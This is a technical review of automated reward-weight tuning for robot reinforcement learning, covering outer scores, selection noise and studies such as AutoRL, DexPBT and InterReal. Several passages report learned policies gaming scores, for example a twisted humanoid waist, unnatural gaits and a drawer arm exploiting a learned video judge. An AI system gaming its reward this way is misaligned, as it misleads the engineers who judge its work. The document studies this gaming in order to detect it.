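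With multi-objective Bayesian optimization, the engineer doesn't have to fix weights between the outer scores in advance, but the search has to spread its training runs over a whole curve of compromises. Some work uses the term "multi-objective" more loosely. For example, Dierkes and colleagues call their variance-penalized score a multi-objective metric, but it is a single number with the trade-off already fixed.

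## How an outer score gets gamed

A search over reward weights can pick a bad candidate for two reasons. The outer score may favor behavior that nobody wants, such as standing still to save energy. Or the score may be sound but noisy, so that a candidate wins because of a lucky seed. Training each candidate on more seeds reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't fix a score that favors the wrong behavior.

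An outer score gets gamed through selection, since the policy never trains on the score and so cannot learn to exploit it directly. Some weights happen to produce a robot that shuffles or falls late in the trial, that robot gets the highest score, and the surrogate model then steers the search toward similar weights.

### Falls and tracking error

Suppose every test episode lasts 1,000 steps with a command of 1 m/s. Policy A walks the whole episode with an error of 0.2 m/s. Policy B has an error of 0.1 m/s but falls at step 500. If the score averages the error only over the steps before a fall, B scores better even though it falls in every episode.

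The fall charge that Li and colleagues use, which bills the commanded speed for every step lost to a fall, closes most of this gap. They give no equation, but the amount follows from the physics. A fallen robot lies still, so its velocity is zero and its error is the size of the command. The charge is what the robot would have scored if the simulator had kept running with the robot on the ground. For an episode of T steps and a fall at step τ, the average over the full episode is

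F = (1/T) [ Σ_{t≤τ} ‖v_t − v_cmd‖ + (T − τ) ‖v_cmd‖ ].

B now scores 0.55, and A still scores 0.2. But the penalty shrinks as the fall comes later. A policy C that has B's error and falls at step 900 scores 0.19, which beats A. At these error levels, any policy that falls after step 889 beats A.

| Policy | Error while walking (m/s) | Fall | Average over surviving steps (m/s) | Average with fall charge (m/s) |
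|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | step 500 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | step 900 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The formula has a larger flaw at low speeds. It counts each step after a fall as an error of ‖v_cmd‖, so falling improves the score whenever the robot's error would otherwise exceed the commanded speed. When the command is zero, those steps count as zero error, but even a good standing policy drifts a little. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s in a simulated 1.91 m humanoid, even after adding a penalty for drifting. Under the formula, that robot would score 0.01 to 0.04, while one that collapsed at the first step would score 0, the best possible score.

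The effect on an average over many commands is small but not negligible. Suppose the commands are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s and a policy has an error of 0.1 m/s at all of them. If it collapsed at once whenever the command was below 0.1 m/s, its average score would improve from 0.100 to 0.095, even though it fell in a tenth of all episodes. This is inferred from the score's definition, not from Li and colleagues' experiments. Their training curves plot the fall rate beside the charged error, which would expose such a policy. Charging a minimum of, say, 0.5 m/s for every lost step would fix the score itself.

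### Energy, caution, success and weighted sums

Mean power is the simplest score to game, because a motionless robot scores exactly 0 W even though its real motors draw current to hold the body up.

Cost of transport rules out standing still, because the distance in the denominator would be zero, but it can reward a robot for ignoring the commanded speed. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, one simulated policy had a cost of transport of 1.16 at 0.3 m/s and 0.95 at 1.0 m/s. At higher speed, the power a robot needs just to stay up is spread over more meters. If the robot had run at 1.0 m/s when commanded to go 0.3 m/s, its score would have been 18% better. A second policy had a cost of transport of 1.14 at 2.1 m/s and 0.74 at 1.0 m/s, so it would have scored better by running at 1.0 m/s when commanded to go 2.1 m/s.

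The same experiments show that a score that counts energy only up to a fall can favor a policy that falls. At 1.6 m/s, one policy finished none of its 20 test runs and had a cost of transport of 1.04, while a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward finished all 20 and had a cost of transport of 1.40. Lower is better, so a search on this number would choose the first policy. Leaving fallen robots out of the average is no safer, because the average for a policy that finishes only on easy ground would then cover only easy ground.

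A score based only on fall rate favors overly cautious gaits. A robot that never falls but shuffles at 0.3 m/s when commanded to move at 1 m/s scores better than one that keeps up and falls 2% of the time. The definition of a fall also matters. Many simulators end an episode when the torso drops below a set height, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how simulated humanoids exploited such a rule. It also describes a six-legged robot that flipped upside down to move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

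A success rate depends on the tolerance the engineer sets. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* allows a 15% error in average speed, so a robot that always walks 14% too slowly scores 100%. So does one that stands still for half the run and moves at double speed for the rest. The policy trained on the hand-engineered reward succeeded in 100% of runs at a commanded speed of 1.9 m/s, 5% at 2.0 and none at 2.1. Success at those commands requires average speeds of at least 1.62, 1.70 and 1.79 m/s. The robot's top speed was therefore probably a little below 1.7 m/s, which means it scored 100% at 1.9 m/s while falling short by 0.2 m/s or more.

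In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. One measures the error when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal and stops. Abuelsamen calls the policy in this case "a judge of its own trial", since its own prediction determines when the error is measured.

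An engineer who sees these loopholes may add several scores together, for example F = tracking error + λ × cost of transport, where lower is better. Suppose one policy has an error of 0.20 m/s and a cost of transport of 1.2, and another has 0.30 m/s and 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the first policy wins, 0.44 to 0.46. With λ = 0.3, the second wins, 0.54 to 0.56. The order flips at λ = 0.25, and physics doesn't determine which λ is right. The engineer is therefore choosing weights again, this time for the outer score. This choice is easier because there are fewer weights and each one applies to a measured property of the finished robot.

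Multiplying the scores avoids explicit weights but still sets a trade-off between them. For two quadruped gaits, *ROOT* multiplies scores for survival, velocity tracking, contact coordination and smoothness. In such a product, a 10% loss in the tracking score cancels an 11% gain in the smoothness score, whether or not the engineer agrees with that trade-off.

### High scorers that engineers rejected

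Bora's humanoid is the clearest case. For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then rotated to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. Bora's explanation is that a joint with no term in the reward drifts to whichever end of its range helps the other terms even slightly. The corrected version gives the waist a target angle to follow. The twisted robot fell in 2.8% of episodes and the corrected one in 5.3%, so a search on fall rate would have picked the twisted one. Its total reward was also higher, 27.4 against 25.7, although the two policies trained on different rewards and the totals are not strictly comparable. Bora trained with a single seed, so luck may explain part of the gap in falls, but it does not explain the jammed waist.

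Bora also found a large error that an average had concealed. The humanoid had to lift one leg, and training became harder when the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, fell below 0.25 rad. If one joint of ten misses its target by e during 30% of the motion, it adds 0.3e/10 = 0.03e to the average. The lifting hip missed by 59°, about 1.03 rad, while the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 rad. The hip could have missed by several radians and still passed. Requiring that the robot not fall didn't help, because it could stay upright by keeping both feet on the ground. This check controlled a training curriculum rather than an outer loop, but the arithmetic applies to any score averaged over joints and time. Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that move and testing that the lifted foot carries less than 1 N.

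In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, two policies reached 100% survival and 100% command success at 0.3 m/s, with costs of transport of 1.16 and 0.91. When the researchers watched the robots, they saw a bounding gait at that low speed, with fast leg movements and a bobbing body, which the paper calls "visibly unnatural and undesirable". A specialist policy with the right gait had a cost of transport of 0.92, almost the same as the better rejected policy, and another with the right gait had 2.10. Ranking by cost of transport would therefore have put a gait the researchers rejected far above one they accepted.

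Measuring the gait directly doesn't fully solve the problem. *ROOT* had a simulated four-legged "ant" crawl sideways like a crab. A language model that watched videos of the policies gave 2.72 out of 5 to the one with the best foot-contact accuracy, 65.2%, and 4.44 to another with 47.7%. The second policy came from ROOT's own search, which uses this kind of video feedback, so its rating may be inflated. Contact accuracy also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points for the top policy. On a quadruped trot, the disagreement was reversed, and a policy with 9.8% on the simulator's measure received 4.61.

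Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case of gaming that carried over to a physical robot. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of several. After they fine-tuned its policy with Robometer, a learned model that scores videos of the robot, task success in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. The results on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy, were as follows.

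| Policy | Success | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the simulator's own completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two fine-tuned policies have success rates within noise of each other, but they differ by 14 points in how often they open the wrong drawer. A search that used only the success rate would hardly distinguish them. Luo and colleagues trace this difference to the starting policy's failures. Most of these made little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well. Training therefore converted low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

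A faulty test can also distort a score before any search begins. Bora tested how well the humanoid withstood pushes by resetting many simulated robots together and pushing them all at the same moment, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. Adding robots would have reduced the noise but not this bias. When Bora spread the pushes randomly over one second, the fall rate while walking rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s. In an outer loop, a fixed push time would favor gaits that happen to have firm footing at that instant.

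Scores from training episodes are also distorted, because policies act partly at random while they train. In Bora's training logs, foot height was 61 to 69% of the target, but with the randomness switched off the robot did not lift its foot at all. Random ankle movements had been tipping the loaded foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's center of mass. This matters for outer loops that save time by using training scores, as in the skating study by Wang and colleagues.

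### The winner's curse

Now suppose that the score measures exactly what the engineer wants, but with noise. If n candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently with a normal distribution, the best score will still look better than the others. Measured in standard deviations, its expected lead over the true value is

E[M_n] = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

The term n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the largest of n scores, because any of the n can be the one at z and the other n − 1 must lie below it. The integral has no simple general solution, but it is easy to compute numerically.

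| Candidates n | 2 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 72 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best (standard deviations) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 2.39 | 2.59 |

Li and colleagues evaluated 72 candidate sets of reward weights per locomotion search. If all 72 had a true tracking error of 0.20 m/s, and measurements varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, the lowest measured error would be about 0.152 m/s. The search would appear to have cut the error by 24% without any real improvement.

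Candidates differ in true score, so part of the winner's measured lead is real. Suppose the true scores and the noise are both normal, with standard deviations s and σ. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is then E[M_n] √(s² + σ²), where M_n is the largest of n independent standard normal draws, and the real share of that lead is s²/(s² + σ²). With s = σ = 0.02 m/s and 72 candidates, the expected lead is 0.068 m/s, and half of it, 0.034 m/s, is real.

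The same 72 training runs could instead cover 24 candidates with three seeds each. Averaging cuts the noise variance to a third, so the winner looks 0.045 m/s better than average, and three quarters of that, again 0.034, is real. The two plans find equally good robots, but the single-seed plan overstates the gain by 0.034 m/s and the three-seed plan by only 0.011. Testing more candidates finds a better robot when the noise is smaller than the true differences between candidates, and running more seeds does when it is larger. These figures assume random candidates and will change with a surrogate model that proposes similar candidates and smooths their scores.

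*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result E[max_h Ḡ_h] ≥ max_h E[Ḡ_h], where Ḡ_h is the average measured score of setting h. On average, the best measured score is at least as high as the true score of the best setting, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

Selection can also leave the engineer worse off than not searching. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied settings for ordinary machine-learning models. In about 10% of cases, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. Most of the damage was mild. Reinforcement learning is usually noisier, so the rate for reward weights could be higher than 10%.

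A fixed seed hides this problem because the noise seems to vanish. Li and colleagues used one seed in their searches, but how lucky that seed is still varies from one reward to the next, and the search still selects for that luck. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) described this as over-tuning to the seed. Its experiment tuned a solver for logic problems on a single problem, so only the random seeds changed between tuning and testing. Li and colleagues also keep the best policy from each run instead of the last one, which adds a smaller selection effect to every score.

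### Fresh seeds, new conditions and a second round

The standard correction is to use the search scores only to choose finalists, then train the finalists again on new seeds and report only the new scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests using far more seeds for retraining, for example 100, than for the search. That takes a long time when each candidate needs 72 minutes to train and score, as on ANYmal-D. Retraining three finalists on five new seeds each takes 15 runs, or 18 hours one after another, on top of about 86 hours for a 72-candidate search.

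Picking the best of three finalists by their new scores brings back a little of the winner's curse, about 0.85 standard errors, or 0.008 m/s with five seeds and a seed spread of 0.02 m/s. Scoring the final choice on a third set of seeds removes this bias. Fresh seeds correct the reported score, but retraining the finalists can't recover the best candidate if luck kept it out of the final three.

Using more seeds during the search leads to better settings, up to a point. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), random search on two simple control tasks found settings that did better on unseen test seeds when it used more tuning seeds. With ten tuning seeds, however, the settings it found did worse, because averaging made the search much harder. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on separate ones.

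Choosing one setting for many conditions also reduces the effect of luck. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared tuning separately for each environment with choosing a single setting for all of them. With ten seeds or fewer, separate tuning overestimated its results several times as much as the single setting did. For reward weights, this suggests averaging the outer score over several terrains and speeds instead of tuning for a single terrain and speed.

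A search can overfit to the test conditions as well as the seeds, and new seeds leave those conditions unchanged. The engineer can keep some terrains and commands out of the outer score and use them only at the end. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* trained its policies on forward commands up to 1.9 m/s, so its tests at 2.0 and 2.1 m/s used held-out commands. Four of the learned policies still succeeded in every run, while the one trained on the hand-engineered reward failed almost all of them. But the tests covered only straight walking, so a policy that stumbles in turns would have passed. Conditions are also no longer held out if the engineer uses the results to adjust the search ranges and runs the search again.

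The simulator can also differ between training and scoring. Radulov and colleagues trained their powder-weighing policies in a simplified simulator and scored them in a more detailed one that included the balance and the container and used smaller time steps. This makes a policy that relies on errors in the simplified physics less likely to get the best score.

### What each safeguard costs

A hard limit, such as a fall rate of at most 5%, stops the search from accepting more falls in exchange for speed. The engineer has to choose the limit, and noise can put a policy on the wrong side of it. With 100 test episodes, a policy that truly falls 4% of the time breaks a 5% limit in 21% of tests, and a policy that falls 7% of the time passes in 29%. In simulation, testing 4,096 robots cuts the standard error to 0.3 percentage points, so only the noise between seeds still takes a lot of compute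 to reduce. A limit also prevents only the type of failure it measures. A 5% limit on falls would have admitted Bora's twisted humanoid and excluded the corrected one.

A variance penalty, like the one Dierkes and colleagues tried, can use the spread over episodes or over seeds. The spread over episodes takes little compute to measure but doesn't show how much the weights depend on a lucky seed. The spread over seeds does, but a standard deviation estimated from three seeds is uncertain by about half its value. Timid robots are often very consistent, so the penalty can strengthen a fall rate's existing bias toward them.

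Watching videos catches problems that no one thought to measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search, which reads only text records, can miss a policy that scores high through unnatural movement. A person watching one 20-second episode at each of nine speeds needs three minutes per candidate, which adds up to 3.6 hours for 72 candidates but only nine minutes for three finalists. If the person reviews only the finalists, though, the search may already have used most of its runs on similar bad gaits. Human judgment is also uneven. Raters who compared *ROOT*'s robots with those from other methods preferred ROOT's in 51 to 63% of pairs, and 51% is close to chance.

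Replacing the person with a model saves time but creates another score to exploit. Robometer recommends ending an episode when its model classifies the attempt as a success. In one set of drawer tests by Luo and colleagues, the model reported success for 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer openings.

Reporting several scores separately would have shown the wrong-drawer problem at once, if one of them had counted wrong drawers. Separate scores also keep a summary from hiding a weak spot. One of Bora's test programs reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, and the result looked clean while another direction had a 38% fall rate. With separate scores, however, the search no longer gives a single winner. If 72 candidates had unrelated scores on two measures, the Pareto set would contain about five of them. With three measures, it would contain about 13.

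### Is a simple score harder to game?

Supporters of the two-level design can argue that a simple outer score is safer than a training reward with fifteen terms. PPO adjusts a large network using the reward from every step of thousands of robots, which gives it many chances to find a loophole. The outer search only picks one of 72 candidates, and that choice carries at most log₂ 72, or about 6 bits, of information about the score. Changing the reward weights also can't directly inflate a fall rate, as it can a reward total.

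The drawer experiments support part of this argument. When Luo and colleagues trained directly on the simulator's own completion signal, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6 (±3.6). Direct training puts far more pressure on a score than an outer loop does, and the completion signal held up, whereas the learned video model did not. But that signal measured exactly what the task required, which few outer scores for walking robots do.

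Bora's humanoid is evidence that having few choices in the outer loop offers little protection against gaming when the inner loop produces the bad behavior. PPO had produced a twisted posture because no reward term covered the waist. Even without any automatic search, the twisted robot had a lower fall rate than the corrected one, so this simple score gave no reason to reject the posture.

An outer score that measures only tracking error can also undo the engineer's earlier work, because the search will lower the weights on the torque and smoothness penalties whenever that improves tracking. Engineers usually added those penalties because robots strained their motors or shook without them. Someone who wants low torque has to include torque in the outer score, set a limit on it, or fix the torque penalty's weight and leave it out of the search.

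## Simulation experiments with black-box search

Automatic searches over reward weights go back at least to 2018. The six studies in this section scored their candidates in simulation. Most treated the training run as a *black box*, where the optimizer supplies settings and reads back a score without using anything that happens inside the run. Only one study chose weights with a Gaussian process. The others used evolutionary methods, a fixed grid or a second learned policy.

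Five of the six studies date from 2018 to 2024. Newer work has moved towards adjusting the weights while a single policy trains, or having a language model propose the reward. The older studies are still useful because some ran controlled comparisons, such as tuning the reward weights versus tuning the *hyperparameters* (the learning algorithm's settings).

### Google's AutoRL

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to drive through offices using a laser scanner. They trained one policy to reach a goal and another to follow a series of waypoints. The goal-reaching reward had six terms, covering time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from obstacles and a bonus for arriving. The path-following reward had four terms. The outer score was the share of episodes that reached the goal for the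 first policy, and the share of waypoints reached for the second.

The optimizer was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary method run through Vizier, Google's tuning service. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

AutoRL first searched the reward weights with the neural networks' sizes fixed. It then fixed the best reward weights and searched the network sizes, scoring each candidate by its total training reward. These scores are comparable because every candidate has the same reward weights. Splitting the search keeps each stage small, but the reward weights are only the best ones found for the first stage's network sizes, and AutoRL did not recheck them after changing the sizes.

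Chiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials over 12 days, 100 at a time, with about 12 hours of training per trial. They trained each candidate once and kept the policy from the best trial, without retraining under new seeds. If all 1,000 candidates were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about 3.2 standard deviations above the true value. However, they tested the final policies in three simulated buildings that the search had never used.

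| Task | Score in training environment, hand-tuned | Score in training environment, AutoRL | Success in new buildings, hand-tuned | Success in new buildings, AutoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.54 | 0.90 | 86.5% | 89% |
| Follow a path | 0.26 | 0.56 | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The large lead over the hand-tuned policy on the goal task almost disappears in the new buildings, possibly because the tests there allowed longer episodes than the 100 seconds used in training. The hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse, which made it twirl along long paths, so the extra time may have reduced its disadvantage.

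A more troubling reason is that the search could change what counted as success, because the tuned parameters include the distance at which a goal or waypoint counts as reached. For waypoints the search chose 0.37 m. For goals the tuned value is 1.0 m, although the setup elsewhere specifies 0.25 m. If each candidate's score used its own radius, a larger radius would raise the score without better driving. Chiang and colleagues defend tuning the waypoint radius because it gives credit for what is feasible on that particular robot. That is a good reason to tune the radius in the reward, but the outer score should use one radius for every candidate.

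The weights the searches selected are also hard to interpret. For reaching a goal, the penalty is 0.12 per collision and 0.45 per time step. For following a path, it is 34.2 per collision and 0.035 per time step. Relative to the time penalty, the collision penalty is over 3,000 times as large for path following as for goal reaching. One search per task is not enough to tell whether the tasks need such different settings or whether the success rate hardly depends on the collision weight, so that the search could have left it almost anywhere.

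The tuned policies also ran on a physical Fetch robot, which drove about 240 m over three runs without a collision. These runs tested the finished policies and were not used to choose the weights.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied AutoRL to four standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to travel, and in the fourth task a humanoid had to stand up from the ground. For each task, the search set three or four reward weights, for progress, control effort, impact (absent for the walker) and staying alive. It chose them to maximize distance travelled or height reached.

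AutoRL uses Bayesian optimization, although its paper calls the method evolutionary. After 100 random candidates, it chose each new one with Gaussian-process bandits, the approach behind the upper confidence bound. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and scored each over 50 episodes. The experiments used both soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO.

The control used Vizier to search over hyperparameters and kept the standard reward. Searching the reward weights beat the control on all four tasks with SAC, but only on the walker and humanoid with PPO. The largest gain was 489%, on the humanoid with SAC, which travelled nearly six times as far as the control.

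The weight search had a smaller space to cover, which favors it in the comparison and may partly explain the result. It set at most four weights, while the hyperparameter search set seven values for SAC and eleven for PPO. An even grid of 1,000 trials would cover between five and six values of each of four weights, but fewer than three values of each of seven hyperparameters and fewer than two of each of eleven. Faust and colleagues also do not report retraining the winners under new seeds.

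The standing task shows why the outer score needs to be graded. Few of the roughly 1,000 agents reached the full height of about 1.4 m. Many stopped at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 m, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A score that counted only full standing would have given all of these agents zero. Even with a graded score, the policy tuned for height only rose to a stable crouch. The policy tuned for the task's standard reward stood up, but then fell and stood up again in a loop.

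The choice of outer score mattered less on the other tasks. Agents tuned for distance did about as well as agents tuned for the standard reward, and on the humanoid they travelled farther. This supports the idea that an engineer can state a simple goal and let the search choose the weights, at least in simulation, where motors don't wear out.

### A grid search scored by a gait formula

Kim, Kim and Park (2023), in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, came closer to real legged robots, although they too worked only in simulation. They tuned reward weights for the quadruped ANYmal and for a 260 kg quadruped of their own design, on rough ground and on stairs. Their reward has terms for velocity tracking, torque, heading and joint motion. They searched only the weights on velocity tracking and torque, two terms that conflict, and fixed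 the rest.

The optimizer was a grid search. The tracking weight took four values from 2 to 12. The torque weight took seven values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻² for ANYmal and four values from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻² for the heavy robot, giving 28 combinations for ANYmal and 16 for the heavy robot. For each robot, PPO trained all combinations at once on about 4,100 simulated copies, with 146 copies per combination for ANYmal and 256 for the heavy robot.

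Dividing the robots among the combinations of weights saves compute, since the whole grid simulates no more robots than one ordinary run. But each policy learns from a small share of the data, and the weights that score best with 146 robots may not do so with 4,096. Each combination had a single training run, so it is unclear how much of a difference in scores comes from the seed.

To compare the policies, Kim, Kim and Park defined a *gait score*. Following their explanation of what each term does, the score for an episode of T steps is

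J = (1/T) Σ_t [ e^(−¼(v_cmd − v_t)²) − |τ_t| − |g_t| ] + Σ_t (p_t − p_{t−1})²,

where v is velocity, τ is joint torque, g measures how far the body tilts (0 when level) and p is the body's position. The first term gives credit for matching the command, the next two charge for torque and tilt, and the last gives credit for covering ground. Higher is better.

The formula has no weights, so every term implicitly has a weight of 1. Torque in newton metres can run to tens or hundreds, while the tracking credit never exceeds 1, so torque dominates the score unless it is rescaled first. The search therefore looks for the best balance between tracking and torque using a formula that already contains an untuned balance between the two.

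The last term also rewards faster walking, whatever the command. Suppose the simulator takes 50 steps per second, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the command is 1 m/s. A robot that follows the command earns 1 for tracking and 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 for movement, a total of 1.4. A robot that runs at 2 m/s earns only 0.78 for tracking but 1.6 for movement, a total of 2.4. Only the extra torque and tilt could bring the faster robot's total below the other's. Kim, Kim and Park acknowledge a trade-off between this term and the commanded speed, but the formula does not limit it.

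The score penalizes falls only lightly. Its first three terms are averages over the steps before any fall, so a robot that falls halfway loses only part of its movement score. The tilt penalty is also poorly suited to stairs, where it is reasonable for the body to follow the slope. It can still be used to compare policies on the same stairs, but it favors those that keep the body level. The score does not measure foot slip or jerky commands.

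For ANYmal, the highest scores lay near the middle of the grid, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough. The highest-scoring regions for the two terrains overlapped. The heavy robot's scores dropped sharply in part of the grid, and it learned to stand still whenever the tracking weight was 2.

Kim, Kim and Park explain that a heavy robot needs a lot of torque to walk, so penalizing torque favors standing still. That can't be the whole explanation if the robot also stood still at a torque weight of 10⁻²⁰, where the penalty is practically zero. Another possible explanation is the shape of the tracking term. At a command of 1 m/s, a motionless robot still earns e^(−1/4) = 0.78 of the full tracking reward, and over commands spread evenly from 0 to 2 m/s it earns 0.75 on average. With a tracking weight of 2, walking perfectly therefore earns only about 0.5 more per step than standing still,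 which must outweigh every other penalty and the risk of falling. With a weight of 12, it earns about 3 more. If this is right, narrowing the tracking term so that standing still earns less would help as much as raising its weight.

Kim, Kim and Park found that the weights strongly affect what a robot learns and that the right values differ between robots. They did not show that the gait score identifies good walking, because they had no independent check, such as a fall rate or a comparison with hand-chosen weights. They planned to replace the grid with a genetic algorithm and to test on hardware.

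### Changing the weights during training

All of these searches keep the weights fixed for a whole training run, but *population-based training* changes them during the run. It trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, and randomly changes the copies' settings. The method had already produced strong agents for video games when *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand, and to a pair of such arms. The arms had to grasp blocks, throw them into a container, or move them to a target position and orientation.

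The search could change several PPO settings and five reward coefficients, for moving the hand to the object, lifting it, getting it clear of the table, moving it towards the target and reaching the target. Populations had 8, 16 or 32 agents. After the first 200 million simulation steps, each agent was ranked every 20 million steps. The top 30% continued unchanged, the middle 40% kept their networks but had their settings mutated, and the bottom 30% became copies of top agents with mutated settings. A mutation gave each setting a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. After a mutation, an agent had 50 million steps to adapt before its next ranking.

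What the engineer wants is a long run of successes without a failure, up to 50 in a row. The number of successes alone would not rank agents fairly, because the task gets harder as an agent improves. Each agent starts with a loose tolerance of 7.5 cm, which shrinks by 10% whenever the agent averages more than three successes, until it reaches 1 cm. An agent still working at 7 cm could easily have more successes than one working at 1 cm. The selection score therefore puts tolerance first:

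- while the tolerance ε is above 1 cm, score = (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01 × successes
- once ε reaches 1 cm, score = 1 + successes

With four successes, an agent at 4.25 cm scores 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54, and an agent at 1 cm scores 5. The score does not include the reward coefficients, so an agent cannot raise its rank just by mutating them upwards.

To save time, Petrenko and colleagues took the scores from training episodes, which include random exploration. The scores also don't account for how violently the arm moves. They acknowledge that their policies push the robot to the limits of its capabilities and could damage real equipment.

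The experiments compared the best agent in a population of eight with the best of eight ordinary PPO runs that used the same amount of computing. Population-based training did better on every task, and on three of them it was the only method to make progress. In the one-arm turning task, none of the eight ordinary runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. With two arms, the best agent achieved almost 40 successes out of 50. The comparison is fair because each method had eight chances to get lucky. But each task appears to have had only one population, so the results don't show how much populations vary.

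Training one agent for 5 billion steps took about 30 hours on one GPU for the one-arm tasks and 40 for the two-arm tasks, so a population of eight took 240 or 320 GPU-hours. The largest experiment, 32 agents for 10 billion steps each, needed about 1,900 GPU-hours at the one-arm speed and reached over 42 successes. Larger populations did better than the population of eight, but they also trained for twice as long, so population size may not explain the whole improvement.

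Did the changing reward weights cause the gains? The final settings of one winning agent suggest that they contributed little.

| Reward coefficient | Start | End | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move hand to object | 50 | 74.8 | 1.50 |
| Lift object | 20 | 22.1 | 1.11 |
| Object clear of table | 300 | 414.4 | 1.38 |
| Move object to target | 200 | 263.5 | 1.32 |
| Reach target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | 1.32 |

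All five reward coefficients rose, by about 32% on average. Petrenko and colleagues normalized returns and advantages so that the overall scale of the reward would not matter. Apart from the common 32% increase, each coefficient stayed within 17% of its starting share. Their reward was also designed to need little tuning, since only one of its main terms is active at each stage of the task. The PPO clipping range, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, grew from 0.1 to 0.26. The gains may therefore come mostly from the PPO settings and from copying successful agents. A run that mutated only the reward coefficients would have separated these effects.

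Population-based training produces a trained policy and a history of changing reward weights, so retraining from scratch with the final weights might not give the same behavior.

Robot-hand research has since moved away from reward tuning. In Abuelsamen's survey, methods that train in simulation outnumbered methods that learn from human demonstrations by 13 to 4 in 2023. Demonstration methods led by 18 to 15 in 2024, and 30 of the 47 papers dated 2025 or 2026 use demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations requires collecting data instead of designing a reward.

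Researchers still write rewards for humanoids with many terms, and *InterReal* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights with a second learned policy. A PPO policy learns to make a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up or push a box by imitating a recorded motion. A *meta-policy*, trained with SAC, uses several tracking errors to reset the reward weights as the PPO policy improves. Liang, Lin and colleagues reason that no fixed set of weights suits the whole training run. For example, balance may deserve more weight early in a lifting task than later.

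A meta-policy receives far more feedback per training run than a search that receives one score at the end. But the feedback is harder to interpret, because a change in weights affects the tracking error only after many PPO updates, and the weights may have changed again by then.

Tracking error is a stronger outer score here than it would be for a robot that only follows a speed command. The recorded motion specifies how the whole body should move, so crawling sideways or jamming the waist would show up as error, provided that the chosen errors cover the joints concerned. Scoring by tracking error also removes an incentive to set one of the reward weights to zero. This weight, θ, appears in a term of the form exp(−θe), where e is the error in the contact between robot and box. At θ = 0 the term gives full reward whatever the contact error, so a meta-policy that maximized total reward would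 choose that value.

Liang and colleagues report the lowest tracking errors and the highest success rates among the methods they compared on the two box tasks, and they ran the policies on a physical G1. In their ablation, the automatic weights beat fixed weights chosen by heuristics, but it remains open whether the automatic weights would beat a good fixed set found by an outer loop. Their system also differed from earlier ones in ways other than the weights, such as training on extra versions of each motion with the box shifted, so the comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

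### Weights, hyperparameters or both

In the most careful of these experiments, Dierkes and colleagues compared searching the reward weights, the hyperparameters, or both together, and gave each option the same budget.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. A lunar lander had to touch down quickly, an "ant" and a humanoid had to walk as far as possible, and a robot arm had to wipe dirt off a table. The searches covered four reward weights for the lander, three each for the ant and the humanoid, and seven for the arm. They also covered seven hyperparameters for PPO and four for SAC, according to the tables of search ranges (the main text swaps these two numbers). Each weight's range ran from 0 to the next power of ten above its default.

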